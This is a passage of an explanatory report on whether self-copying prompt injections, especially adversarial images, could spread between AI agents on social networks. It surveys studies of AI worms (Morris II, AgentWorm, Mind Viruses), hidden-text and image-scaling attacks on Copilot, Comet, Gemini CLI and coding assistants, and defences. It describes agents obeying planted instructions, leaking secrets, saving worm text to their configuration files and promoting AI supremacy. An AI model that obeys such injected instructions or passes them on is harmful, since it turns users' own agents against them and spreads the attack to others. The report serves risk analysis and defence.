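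The differences between platforms are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers allowed larger changes on some than on others, up to 1 step out of 255 on Facebook, 2 on QQ and 3 on WeChat. Larger changes usually survive better, so the low rates on QQ and WeChat suggest that these platforms alter pictures more heavily. But the QQ figure of 8% represents only four pictures.

These rates are probably too high to use for *v* in the formula. Any wrong label counted as a success, but a hijack needs a particular command, and slight damage to the perturbation could spoil it. The perturbation also has to work after the agent does its own resizing.

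Resizing could even help an attacker who hides words that appear only when the picture shrinks. For *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) made 300 such pictures and tested them on four commercial vision-language models. An attack counted as a success if the model didn't report the hidden instruction at 512 by 512 pixels but did at a smaller size. The average success rate was 58.75% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 by 128, and 5.60% at 336 by 336.

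The effect is therefore strongest at about thumbnail size and weak at the sizes at which people usually view pictures. Agents also rarely obeyed the instructions they read. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, agents did what the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases. The researchers resized the pictures themselves and did not upload them to a social network.

### One stored file or many copies

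Goel and colleagues explain that Twitter's official retweet function forwards the original post and records its ID. Such a retweet should show the picture Twitter has already stored, so Twitter would re-encode the image only once. Deleting the original should also remove the picture from every retweet. Other platforms' repost buttons may work differently.

Users can also copy a post by hand, and Twitter treated such copies as new posts with no formal connection to the original. Official retweets made up 65% of the reposts that Goel and colleagues analysed, and the rest were copies. Their data consisted of links, so even a copied post led to the same picture on the same website. An agent that saves a picture and uploads it again creates a new file, which the platform has to find and delete separately.

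The difference also changes the meaning of *v*. In the opening example, half of the images survived re-encoding, and the formula applied this chance to every share. If agents use a repost button that reuses the stored file, the image either survives the first upload or it doesn't. If it fails, *R* is zero. If it survives, *v* no longer reduces later shares, so *R* is

4 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

An image that has survived the upload then needs to reach only 10 agents per share, instead of 20, to produce one new share on average. If agents upload a new copy each time, damage to the image could build up, but Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested only one upload, so their results don't show how much.

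### Two posts that copied themselves

Self-copying posts have spread on social networks before, although they relied on website flaws instead of AI agents. On October 4, 2005, the programmer Samy Kamkar released a worm on MySpace. When a user viewed an infected profile, code hidden in it copied itself to the user's profile and sent Kamkar a friend request.

According to Computerworld's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity*, Kamkar had 200 friend requests after eight hours, and more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests after 13 hours. Within 20 hours of the worm's release, over a million users had run its code. These figures imply that the number of affected users doubled roughly every hour from the eighth hour on, as expected from a worm with a reproduction number well above 1. MySpace stopped this kind of attack by fixing the flaw in its site.

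The other case is closer to Gal's example because the post retweeted itself. On June 11, 2014, a tweet containing a short piece of code began to spread through TweetDeck, a Twitter-owned application that many heavy users relied on. TweetDeck ran the code instead of displaying it as text. In eWeek's *TweetDeck Hit by XSS Vulnerability*, a journalist who was using the application at the time reported that merely viewing such tweets retweeted them from his account. According to The Conversation's *How the love of one teenager brought TweetDeck to its knees*, a 19-year-old Austrian discovered the flaw while trying to add a heart symbol to his tweets.

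One of these tweets spread 38,000 times in two minutes, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *TweetDeck temporarily brought down by XSS hack*. The Conversation puts the total at around 80,000 retweets, including one by the BBC to its ten million followers. As with the picture cascades, we can't tell from the count how many generations the tweet went through, because a retweet by one very large account could have produced much of the total.

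Twitter first announced a fix about an hour and a half after the trouble began, but the retweets continued. It then shut off TweetDeck's access to tweets. Inquirer Technology's *Tweet self-propagates through TweetDeck* (2014) reports that this lasted about an hour, while The Conversation describes an outage of several hours. AFP's *Security flaw takes down Twitter's TweetDeck (Update)* (2014) reports that Twitter restored the service after verifying its fix.

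Both worms had a large advantage over an altered image because a vulnerable browser or application runs the code almost every time. Among people who used the vulnerable software, the formula's *s*, *h* and *c* were all close to 1, and no image processing interfered. Nearly all of these viewers therefore passed the post on, compared with one agent in twenty in the invented example.

Each of these worms spread through a flaw in software that one company controlled, which also made it easier to stop. Twitter, for example, could shut off TweetDeck while it fixed the flaw. Agents that read a feed come from different companies and may look like ordinary visitors to the platform, so the platform might have no single application to shut off. It could still delete the original post, which would be enough if the agents had used an official repost button, but not if they had uploaded their own copies.

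## Self-copying text instructions: the closest working demonstrations

An image can spread through agents only if an agent that obeys it also passes it on in a form that works on the next agent. Researchers have tested this step mostly with text. Their results are relevant to images because a VLM processes image and text vectors in one sequence. Once an instruction has taken effect, passing it on is much the same task whether it came from a sentence or a picture. Experiments with text worms are weaker evidence of how an image takes effect, because a model can read a sentence and refuse to follow it, whereas an attacker calculates an image perturbation to produce a particular output directly.

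### An email worm with a version in a picture

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a worm for AI email assistants. One version travelled in an image. The researchers wrote an email program that used LLaVA to label each incoming message as spam, as needing a reply or as worth forwarding, and then acted on the label. LLaVA labelled a real advertising email, which had a picture attached, as spam. The researchers then used their access to the model's parameters to change the picture slightly, and LLaVA labelled the same email as worth forwarding.

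Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm* quotes Nassi as saying that the image had a self-replicating prompt encoded in it. This is a loose description. The perturbation made the model write a short reply containing the label "forward", and ordinary code in the email program then forwarded the picture. The picture contained no hidden sentence, and the model didn't reproduce the picture or any instruction in its answer.

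Even so, this test came closer to a self-replicating image than *Agent Smith* did in one respect. The program forwarded the email only because the image had changed the model's decision, whereas the agents in *Agent Smith* had to send a picture in every chat. But the program needed only a single label from the model to forward the email, so the agent didn't have to find or click a button. The image's task was also easier because the email's text travelled with it and the program always asked the same questions. The model would therefore receive nearly the same input at each hop, unlike an agent that reads a social media feed.

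Cohen and colleagues measured which addresses the model chose from eight recent emails. They did not measure how far the image would spread, because they reasoned that the "forward" label guaranteed it would. Five of the eight positions in the email list were chosen more than half the time, so the program would forward the altered email to more than 2.5 people on average. If the image worked every time, *R* would exceed 1 as long as at least 40% of those people used the same program and model. Nobody has tested whether it would work every time, and the program existed only in the laboratory.

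### The text version over 20 hops

The text version of Morris II targets assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning they look up relevant stored emails before writing a new one. If the assistant looks up an infected email, it may copy the instructions into its draft, along with private information from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the new email, and the cycle can start again.

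In a January 2025 revision of the paper, Cohen and colleagues tested this with 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the former energy company Enron. When the assistant looked up 20 emails at a time, about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts it wrote with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash contained both the instructions and private data. An infected assistant would therefore have to email more than five uninfected users of similar assistants to cause more than one new infection on average.

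The researchers also passed the instructions through 50 simulated chains of 20 mailboxes each. The exact text and its harmful effect survived in over 90% of cases up to the 11th hop. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the model received. When the researchers compared models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate was about 100% after 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's had dropped to 64%. Since a lost instruction can't come back, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average failure rate was about 2% per hop.

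These chains measure only copying, because every assistant is assumed to look up the infected email. The one-in-five rate also includes the lookup, so it is a better guide to how fast the worm could spread.

### AgentWorm and the channels it used

Morris II ran on software its makers had written for the purpose. In *AgentWorm*, researchers used unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source personal-agent program with over 40,000 active installations. The agents ran on an isolated test system and exchanged messages through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected the first agent by hand, then let the agents interact.

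An attack counted as a success only if the next agent saved the instructions in its configuration file, carried out a harmful task after restarting, and included the instructions in its reply to an ordinary message. The worm reached new agents in three ways. An infected agent could send a link to a web page, recommend an add-on from a public marketplace, or send the instructions directly. In 2,250 trials, the success rates, in percent, were:

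| Model | Web page | Add-on | Direct message | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66 | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| GLM-5 | 39 | 90 | 39 | 56 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42 | 87 | 39 | 56 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37 | 53 | 31 | 40 |

For these figures, the infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt, success ranged from 22% with Kimi-K2.5 to 62% with Minimax-M2.5. A post in a feed doesn't allow further persuasion if an agent hesitates.

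When GLM-5 received the instructions by direct message, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials if the task was to collect information about the computer, but in only 16% if it was to fetch further orders from the attacker. These results contradict the researchers' own conclusion that success depended entirely on the channel, not the harmful task.

Some agents spread the worm without carrying out its harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 carried out the task in 48% of trials but passed the instructions on in 55%, because it sometimes saved them and then refused to run the harmful command. Blocking that command therefore doesn't necessarily stop the spread.

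The researchers also followed 90 longer chains for up to five hops, apparently using Minimax-M2.5, the study's default and most susceptible model. Each hop succeeded 96% of the time with add-ons, 86% with web pages and 74% with direct messages. If those rates stayed constant, 82% of add-on chains would complete five hops, but only 22% of direct-message chains would. An add-on or web page stays the same however many agents recommend it, whereas in direct messages each agent wrote the instructions out again, and they gradually became vaguer and less authoritative.

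Agents never removed the instructions on their own, even after five restarts. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates an agent from the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. But none of the public configurations the researchers examined enabled the controls that would break the cycle.

### Mind viruses and the 20 hand-overs

In *Mind Viruses*, researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic studied instructions that spread through conversation. They first tested teams of six agents working on a coding project. One agent, which could only send direct messages, tried to persuade the others to support a cause, such as protecting whales or putting AI in charge of people. Another agent counted as infected if it clearly promoted the cause in its memory file at the end.

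The whale message spread more readily than the harmful ones. The AI supremacy message spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Much of the spread came directly from the first agent. When that agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convince the others, the message rarely got further.

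The second test used chains of up to 10 hops. Two agents met, exchanged messages for up to 10 turns each, and then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. One of these files was added to the agent's standing instructions whenever it started. The researchers tried to spread four tasks, from writing an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. An agent counted as infected if its files would probably make it spread the instructions at its next meeting.

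Where an agent saved the self-copying text greatly affected how often it spread. The 88% of infected agents that saved it in their standing instructions infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and infected the next agent in only 17% of meetings, usually because they never mentioned the text. The average is about 50%, so an infected agent would have to meet about two uninfected agents to infect one.

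The Russian magazine Xakep reports that all four tasks survived 20 hand-overs in longer runs, and that some versions had become more infectious by the end. For each hand-over, the researchers ran several meetings, dropped the agents that resisted, and continued from those that had become infected. If half of meetings lead to infection, ten meetings all fail only about once in a thousand hand-overs, so a chain nearly always continues. With only one meeting per hand-over, the chance of getting through 20 agents in a row would be about one in a million. The runs show that the instructions remain infectious after being copied many times, but not that agents would meet often enough for the instructions to spread.

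Resistance also depended on the situation. GPT-5.4 had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted in both. Even when the researchers put the instructions into its own file, it deleted them and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant.

A one-paragraph warning in the agents' standing instructions about ideas that try to spread themselves stopped nearly all infections. Some of the warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the self-copying instructions. According to Xakep, the researchers then spent 15 rounds adapting those instructions to get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. None of more than 150 variants infected more than one agent in a chain. Agents with coding tasks often forgot to pass the instructions on, so ordinary work also gave some protection, though less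 than the warning did.

The most relevant test for social media used a local copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The methods that had worked in direct conversation failed when the instructions had to spread through posts. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts weakened the effect. When a post did infect an agent, the agent's own posts contained so little of the original instructions that they never infected other agents. The researchers achieved moderate success only with Gemini 3 Flash, by combining the message with a program that overwrote the agent's standing instructions when run.

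The researchers also searched an archive of posts from the real Moltbook. They found about 2,000 suspected attempts from around 400 authors, according to Xakep, but no case of one spreading successfully between agents.

### Hidden text in Word documents

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues predicted that AI worms would appear in real products, perhaps within two or three years. A researcher's test in Microsoft's Copilot for Word has since come close to confirming this. Joos reports that Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a document as tiny white text. When a user asked Copilot to write a new document using the infected one as a source, Copilot followed the instructions and copied them into the new file. The same thing happened again if someone then used that file as a source or template.

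Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on March 31, 2026, and twice tried and failed to fix it. Måløy published his findings after 144 days, with the flaw still unfixed, but withheld the text of the instructions. Joos gives no success rate and doesn't say how many documents in a row Måløy infected.

Copilot copies the instructions in this attack, but they spread only when someone chooses an infected document as a source and the new file reaches another Copilot user. People can spread the instructions without knowing it, just as they can when they repost an altered picture because they like it.

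Other kinds of files can serve the same purpose. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an overview of attacks that begin with prompt injection, describes a demonstration called AgentHopper. It spread between AI coding assistants through git repositories, which programmers use to store and share code.

### Text and images as carriers

Readable text can affect more models than an adversarial perturbation can. The instructions in *AgentWorm* worked on models from five developers, with success rates between 40% and 84%. If each of these models ran a fifth of all agents, the text would succeed against 63% of the agents. A perturbation that always worked on one model and never on the others would succeed against only 20%. The difference would be smaller if most agents ran the same model, or if many models refused the text, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in *Mind Viruses*.

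A text instruction can also still work after an agent summarises or rewords it, but these changes can remove what the attacker wanted to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, agents kept passing messages on, but some of the causes the messages promoted faded over successive hops. For example, a message about AI rights turned into a general appeal for agents to take one another seriously. The versions that lasted best contained instructions to copy the text word for word.

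A perturbation doesn't survive rewording, because an agent's description of an altered picture contains nothing that could hijack another agent. The models in these experiments write text and can't reproduce the pixels, so other software has to copy the file. This can help an attacker. The chains in *AgentWorm* lasted longest when agents passed on a link or an add-on instead of rewriting the instructions, and a repost button that reuses a stored picture would preserve the perturbation in the same way. The weakening that stopped the text in the simulated Moltbook would not affect such a picture. However, the perturbation may fail after a hop or two if the platform re-encodes each copy.

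The greater difficulty for an image is getting the agent to share it. Text worms mostly spread through tasks agents already do, such as answering messages and drafting emails. An agent that has read the instructions only has to include them in what it writes next, whereas an image on a typical social network spreads only if the agent presses a share button.

Adversarial images are harder to notice than text instructions. Someone who reads an infected message may see that it contains instructions for an AI, unless the attacker has hidden them as in the Word documents. A filter can also look for text that a model has copied from its input to its output. Cohen and colleagues built one that caught every infected email in their main test and raised false alarms for 1.5% of harmless ones. Such a filter would probably miss the Morris II image, because the model's output contained only a short reply,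 not the picture.

The warning paragraph may not carry over to images either. It works on text because the model can recognise a message written to spread. A perturbation contains no such message for the model to recognise, and *Mind Viruses* did not test the warning against images.

Some self-copying text resembles a perturbation more than an instruction. *Mind Viruses* mentions an earlier study by Yu and colleagues, who calculated strings of characters that a model repeats as soon as it reads them. These strings spread effectively, but the agents could no longer do any other work. Users would easily notice an image worm with the same side effect. To stay hidden for long, the worm would have to make the agent share the image and then return to its task.

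### Programs that copy themselves to other machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a program that, unlike text and image worms, uses a language model to break into each new machine. The program was designed to change its approach when an attack failed, and it was tested in a closed virtual network.

The program has its own language model, so it doesn't need its victim to use AI. A text or image worm instead uses an agent that the victim already runs, and can do only what that agent is able and allowed to do. Fixing ordinary software flaws would close some of the program's routes into a computer, but wouldn't stop an agent from obeying a post.

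The version that spread on the simulated Moltbook combined a message with a program, but it still relied on the victim's agent to run the program and repost the message.

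## Reports from deployed products and live platforms

In September 2025, Scientific American and PetaPixel wrote that nobody had reported an altered image taking over an agent outside an experiment, let alone an image spreading from one agent to another. Those statements are a year old, so there may have been cases since. Researchers have since shown that commercial products will obey instructions in pictures, but they staged the attacks themselves and used written words rather than adversarial perturbations calculated to control a model.

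How much the lack of reports proves depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. Let *p* be the probability, before considering any reports, that a certain kind of attack has happened. Let *d* be the chance that somebody would have noticed and reported it. If there is no report, the probability falls to

*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*)

If *p* is 10%, the lack of reports reduces the probability to 1.1% when *d* is 90%, but only to 9.1% when *d* is 10%.

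A worm as large as the one on MySpace, which reached over a million users within a day, would be hard to miss because the same picture would appear on thousands of accounts whose owners hadn't shared it. A single hijack is much easier to overlook. The picture looks normal, so the account's owner might blame an unexpected repost on a mistake by the agent or a stolen password. The press statements are therefore good evidence that no large image worm had spread by September 2025, but weak evidence about isolated hijacks.

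Attackers also had few targets. Yarin Gal told Scientific American in 2025 that he expected agents to become common within two years, which implies that they weren't common yet. Hidden text was also an easier method, and websites that Zscaler found already used it against agents. Attackers who can write a sentence have little reason to calculate an image for one model. Neither explanation means that an image attack would fail, and the first becomes weaker as more people use agents.

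A worm would spread more easily on a social network populated by agents, such as Moltbook, than on an ordinary social network. The archive search in *Mind Viruses* found people already trying to spread text instructions there, but none who had succeeded. A search for suspicious wording would miss an adversarial image, because the text of the post could be about anything. But an image can't affect agents that read only the network's text.

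### Faint text in a browser's screenshots

The closest match to the start of Gal's story comes from Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Users can take a screenshot of a web page and ask the assistant about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, reports that researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a picture using light blue text on a yellow background, which is hard for people to see. When a user took a screenshot of a page containing the picture, the assistant read the text and treated it as a request. The text could direct the assistant to use its browser tools against the user.

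Such an assistant works in a browser where the user may be logged in to email, a bank or a social network. Browsers normally stop one website from interfering with another, but this protection doesn't help when the assistant moves between sites with the user's permissions. Chaikin and Sahib warn that even a Reddit comment could lead an assistant to act on a different site. By the same reasoning, a picture on one site could cause a post on another, although Brave didn't test this.

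The agent in Gal's example comes across the picture while doing something else, whereas the attack on Comet required the user to take the screenshot. Brave also tested Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but obeyed visible ones. The attack on Fellou used ordinary page text instead of a picture. The user only had to ask the browser to open the attacker's page, because Fellou sent the page's content to its language model without being asked to summarise it.

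The Comet result may not apply to perturbations. Chaikin and Sahib suspect that Comet uses a separate program to extract text from screenshots, but they couldn't confirm this because Comet's code isn't public. If they are right, the language model receives the extracted text and may never process the image's pixels, in which case a perturbation designed to control the model would have no effect through this route.

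Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on October 1, 2025, and published it on October 21. It had reported the Fellou problem on August 20. Its timeline lists no fix for either browser. Brave was planning AI features for its own browser, so it had a commercial interest in publicising its rivals' flaws. But it published demonstrations of both attacks.

### Words that appeared when Google's software shrank a picture

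In the main demonstration by Trail of Bits, a user uploaded a large, harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant for programmers. The software shrank the picture, which made hidden instructions readable to the model. The assistant then used Zapier, a service that connects applications, to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address without asking the user for permission.

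The same method worked on Gemini's website and programming interface, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, an AI agent from another company. It also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Google's site for developers. That site showed the user the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so the user couldn't have seen the instructions on the screen. Trail of Bits describes the weakness as widespread but doesn't report how often the attack failed.

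Google disputed that this was a flaw in its product. According to AllMind, a site that analyses news for investors, Google said the attack depended on users manually turning off a protection. Trail of Bits says it used the default configuration for Zapier's connection, which sets Gemini CLI to approve every action automatically. Both accounts can be true, because Zapier's default isn't Gemini CLI's default. But a user who followed Zapier's setup could have switched off the confirmation step without realising what it protected against.

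A scaling attack makes small, calculated changes to a picture, as the Oxford patches do, but its changes act on the program that shrinks the picture rather than on the model. The summary of a talk that Trail of Bits gave at the Black Hat Europe security conference in 2025 calls these changes "invisible pixel perturbations". Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted combination of nearby pixels in the large one, and some of those pixels count much more than others. By changing mainly the pixels that count most, an attacker can make an ordinary sentence appear in the small picture, where the model reads it, while the large picture looks nearly the same.

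This attack therefore doesn't require access to the model's parameters, but the attacker has to know how the product shrinks pictures. Programs do this differently, and Trail of Bits had to identify each product's method before attacking it. Whether an attack transfers from one product to another thus depends on the resizing software rather than the model.

On a social network, a picture used in a scaling attack would go through more steps than in these tests. The platform might resize it on upload, the browser would then fit it to the page, and the agent's software would shrink the whole screenshot. Trail of Bits gave its pictures directly to the assistants, so its results don't show whether the hidden words would appear when an agent views the picture in a feed.

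### A picture in a software project

Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) describes a more recent attack on AI coding assistants, which the academic ASSET Research Group developed as a proof of concept. The attacker proposes a change to a software project. The change adds a picture containing instructions and a reference to the picture in AGENTS.md, a file that tells AI assistants how to work on the project. Human reviewers may check the code without opening the picture. Later, when a developer gives an assistant an ordinary task, the assistant reads the picture, collects secrets from private files and writes them, disguised, into the project's code.

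The attack relied on the AGENTS.md file, which instructed the assistant to trust the picture. A stranger's post doesn't normally come with such an endorsement. Once accepted, the picture stays in the project and can affect later tasks, which would be useful to a worm. But the attack made the assistant leak secrets and didn't make it copy the picture into other projects.

The attack's success depended more on the coding tool than on the model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet leaked the secrets in Cursor and Antigravity. In Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool, the same model read the same instructions but refused on the grounds that stealing secrets was inappropriate. Claude Code refused with every model the researchers tried. Malwarebytes attributes the difference to the software around the model, which determines what files the assistant loads, which instructions it treats as trusted and what protections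 apply.

The formula for a feed includes *s*, the share of agents whose model is susceptible to the image. The Ghostcommit results suggest that a realistic estimate of *s* would have to count combinations of model and software, because two agents with the same model can respond differently.

Claude Code's refusals offer only limited reassurance about image worms. Claude Code could read the request and recognise it as theft, but it couldn't do that with a perturbation. Even with written instructions, an agent might have less reason to refuse, because sharing a photo of a singer looks far more innocent than copying passwords into public code.

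Rankiteo's *CodeRabbit and GitHub*, which republishes a BleepingComputer report, says the researchers informed the affected companies. Malwarebytes' account, dated July 13, 2026, doesn't mention any fixes.

### What developers report about their own agents

A demonstration can prove that a product obeyed a picture on a particular date, but it can't show how often other users would have been affected. For that, an attack has to be repeated many times under known conditions. AI developers run such tests and publish some of the results, often in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's figures for its Claude models include these:

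| Model | Type of agent | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | Off | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 per environment | On | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen-using | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen-using | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Screen-using | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 per environment | Off | 31.5% |

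The Opus 4.5 figures come from Anthropic and give the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from the February 2026 system card and the Opus 4.8 figure from the May 2026 card.

These rates depend strongly on the test. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards, but single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time against a screen-using agent with the same model. An agent that works through a social media feed would be more like the screen-using agent. None of these rates is specific to images, so they can't replace the missing measurements for perturbations.

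The increase from 17.8% to 78.6% also shows that some situations were much harder to attack than others. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸ ≈ 0.79

The actual test took 200 attempts to reach about the same level. Many of the later attempts must have been in situations where earlier ones had already failed.

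The single-attempt rate is the closer comparison for an image worm, though neither figure fits exactly. Someone who attacks one agent can keep changing the attack until it works, but a posted picture stays the same for every agent that sees it. The single-attempt rate could still be too low, because an attacker could test many pictures in private and post only the best one.

The 31.5% for Opus 4.8 could be either the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of the 129 test environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, since VentureBeat describes both measures. It is probably the first. Forty environments out of 129 would be 31.0% and 41 would be 31.8%, so no whole number of environments gives 31.5%, whereas 406 successes in 1,290 attempts would. If so, nearly one attempt in three succeeded before the safeguards were switched on.

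Opus 4.8 wasn't necessarily weaker than Opus 4.5, which had a rate of 8.0%, because professional attackers tested the newer model and an automated attacker tested the older one. The coding results are also hard to compare. Opus 4.8 failed in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards, while Opus 4.6 had a rate of zero. But the Opus 4.8 test used an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that adapted to the model's responses. Rates from such different tests provide little evidence about whether models are getting safer.

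Comparisons within one test are more useful, and suggest large improvements in 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an independent summary of Anthropic's results, reports that single attack attempts succeeded 0.43% of the time against a screen-using agent running Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 17.8% for Opus 4.6. Some of the summary's other numbers are inconsistent with each other, but its figure for Opus 4.6 matches VentureBeat's.

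Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, but if attacks succeeded in 2.3% of such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. In Gray Swan's separate test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

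Such improvements would make it much harder for a worm made of readable instructions to spread. Suppose that every agent on a platform runs the same model, every picture survives re-encoding and each successful injection leads to a share. The number of agents that must see each share for the worm to keep spreading is then 1 divided by the success rate, or about 6 agents at 17.8% and about 230 at 0.43%.

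A real platform would have agents from several companies, and some would be much easier to hijack. *Prompt Injection Robustness* also describes a comparison of 14 models in which attackers had 100 attempts. The success rate was 4.8% for Mythos Preview but as high as 75.6% for Google's Gemini models. The Opus 5 result applies to Anthropic's own software, and the Ghostcommit tests showed that a Claude model can behave differently in another company's tool.

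It is also uncertain how well these improvements protect against perturbations, since a model may have learned only to recognise written instructions. Claude's parameters aren't public, so an attacker would have to use an image developed on another model, and such images rarely transferred between models in the laboratory. Alasdair Paren, a co-author of the Oxford study, told Scientific American that many companies rely on this kind of secrecy for security. He warned that it also makes weaknesses in their systems difficult for outsiders to find.

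## Tests of defences, from the image to the platform

Keeping a model's parameters secret makes it harder to calculate an image for that model, but it doesn't protect agents built on open models. Other defences act on the picture, the agent's action, the contact between agents or the platform. None of them has to work every time. If a defence prevents a share *q* of new reshares, the reproduction number falls from *R* to (1 − *q*)*R*, so the spread stops if

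*q* > 1 − 1/*R*

An image with an *R* of 1.1 dies out if the defence prevents a little more than 9% of reshares. With an *R* of 2, the defence has to prevent more than half, and with an *R* of 10, as in the standard *Agent Smith* simulation, more than 90%. The share of agents that have the defence matters as much as how often it works. If half of all agents have a defence that works 80% of the time, it prevents about 40% of reshares, which is enough to stop any image with an *R* below 1.67.

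### Changing the picture before the model sees it

A perturbation consists of many small changes that work together, so altering the image before the model receives it may disrupt them. *MIP against Agent* suggests random cropping, recompression and blurring, but doesn't test them. It warns that these defences could also make the agent worse at reading the screen.

Han and colleagues measured both effects for WebMirage, their attack on shopping agents. The attack could change each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. They applied each filter to every product picture on the page, including the harmless ones. They also tested three tools that check the page's text, descriptions of its pictures or the agent's actions for signs of an attack.

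| Defence | Correct choices without an attack | Attack success | Stops the spread if *R* was below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 91.9% | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 89.3% | 75.2% | 1.22 |
| Blurring | 100.0% | 82.5% | 1.11 |
| Random noise, up to 8 steps | 90.2% | 81.4% | 1.13 |
| Random noise, up to 16 steps | 58.5% | 45.7% | 2.01 |
| WebSentinel (checks text) | 98.6% | 86.5% | 1.06 |
| Consistency Check (checks picture descriptions) | 92.5% | 90.5% | 1.02 |
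| WebGuard (checks actions) | 100.0% | 91.9% | 1.00 |

The last column applies the formula above to the drop in attack success. It is only a rough guide, because choosing a product isn't the same as pressing a share button.

Blurring did not worsen the agent's performance on ordinary tasks in these tests, but it did little to stop the attack. The stronger noise halved the attack's success, but the agent then made the wrong choice in about 40% of ordinary tasks. Random changes mostly cancel out in the weighted-sum example, so it makes sense that noise has to damage the picture's content before it weakens the attack much.

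The filters' harm to accuracy may be slightly overstated, because the researchers had kept only tasks that the agent completed correctly without an attack. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and a filter could lower it but not raise it.

A defence can also help by forcing attackers to make larger changes, which people are more likely to notice. On the retail tasks, WebMirage succeeded in 73.2% of cases with a budget of 8 steps, 93.8% with 16 and 98.9% with 32.

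Purification cleans a picture more thoroughly by having a generative model reconstruct it, ideally keeping the content and removing the perturbation. One version adds noise to the picture, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators. An agent would have to do this for every screenshot, and the reconstruction could garble small text that the agent needs to read.

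Developers can instead train the vision encoder to resist perturbations. They look for parameters *θ* that

minimise, on average over many pictures, the maximum of *L*(*θ*; *x* + *δ*) over all *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*.

The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer step trains the encoder to give the right result despite it. This takes much more computation than ordinary training, because every training step includes an attack. It also prepares the encoder only for the kinds of perturbation used in training.

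*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2024) describes purification and this kind of training as effective against perturbations but computationally intensive. Aichberger and colleagues are less optimistic, noting that new attacks keep exposing weaknesses in models that researchers had presumed robust. No study discussed here reports a test of either method on an agent that reads the screen.

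### Correcting the model while it writes

Wang and colleagues developed ASTRA, a defence that needs less computation and works by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. To build it, they made 16 adversarial images, hid random parts of each, and recorded how this affected the probability that the model would begin a compliant answer to a harmful request. This identified the parts most responsible for the jailbreak. They then averaged the difference between the activations with and without those parts to get a direction, *v*, associated with jailbreaks.

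As the model writes, ASTRA replaces its activations *h* with

*h* − *α* × max(‖*h*‖ cos *φ*, 0) × *v*/‖*v*‖

Here *α* sets the strength of the correction, and *φ* is the angle between *v* and the difference between *h* and its average over many ordinary inputs. If the activations don't point towards *v*, the maximum is zero and nothing changes. This is meant to leave ordinary requests unaffected.

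With a budget of 16 steps, ASTRA reduced the success rate of jailbreak images from 67.3% to 6.1% on Qwen2-VL and from 44.6% to 9.1% on MiniGPT-4. JailGuard, an older defence that has to generate several answers to each request, reduced the rates to 19.1% and 30.0%. On MiniGPT-4 without a defence, 24.6% of harmful requests succeeded even with an unaltered picture. ASTRA's 9.1% is below that rate, so it must have made the model more cautious in general as well as countering the perturbation. Wang and colleagues report that ASTRA has little effect on ordinary performance and still works against attackers who adapt to it.

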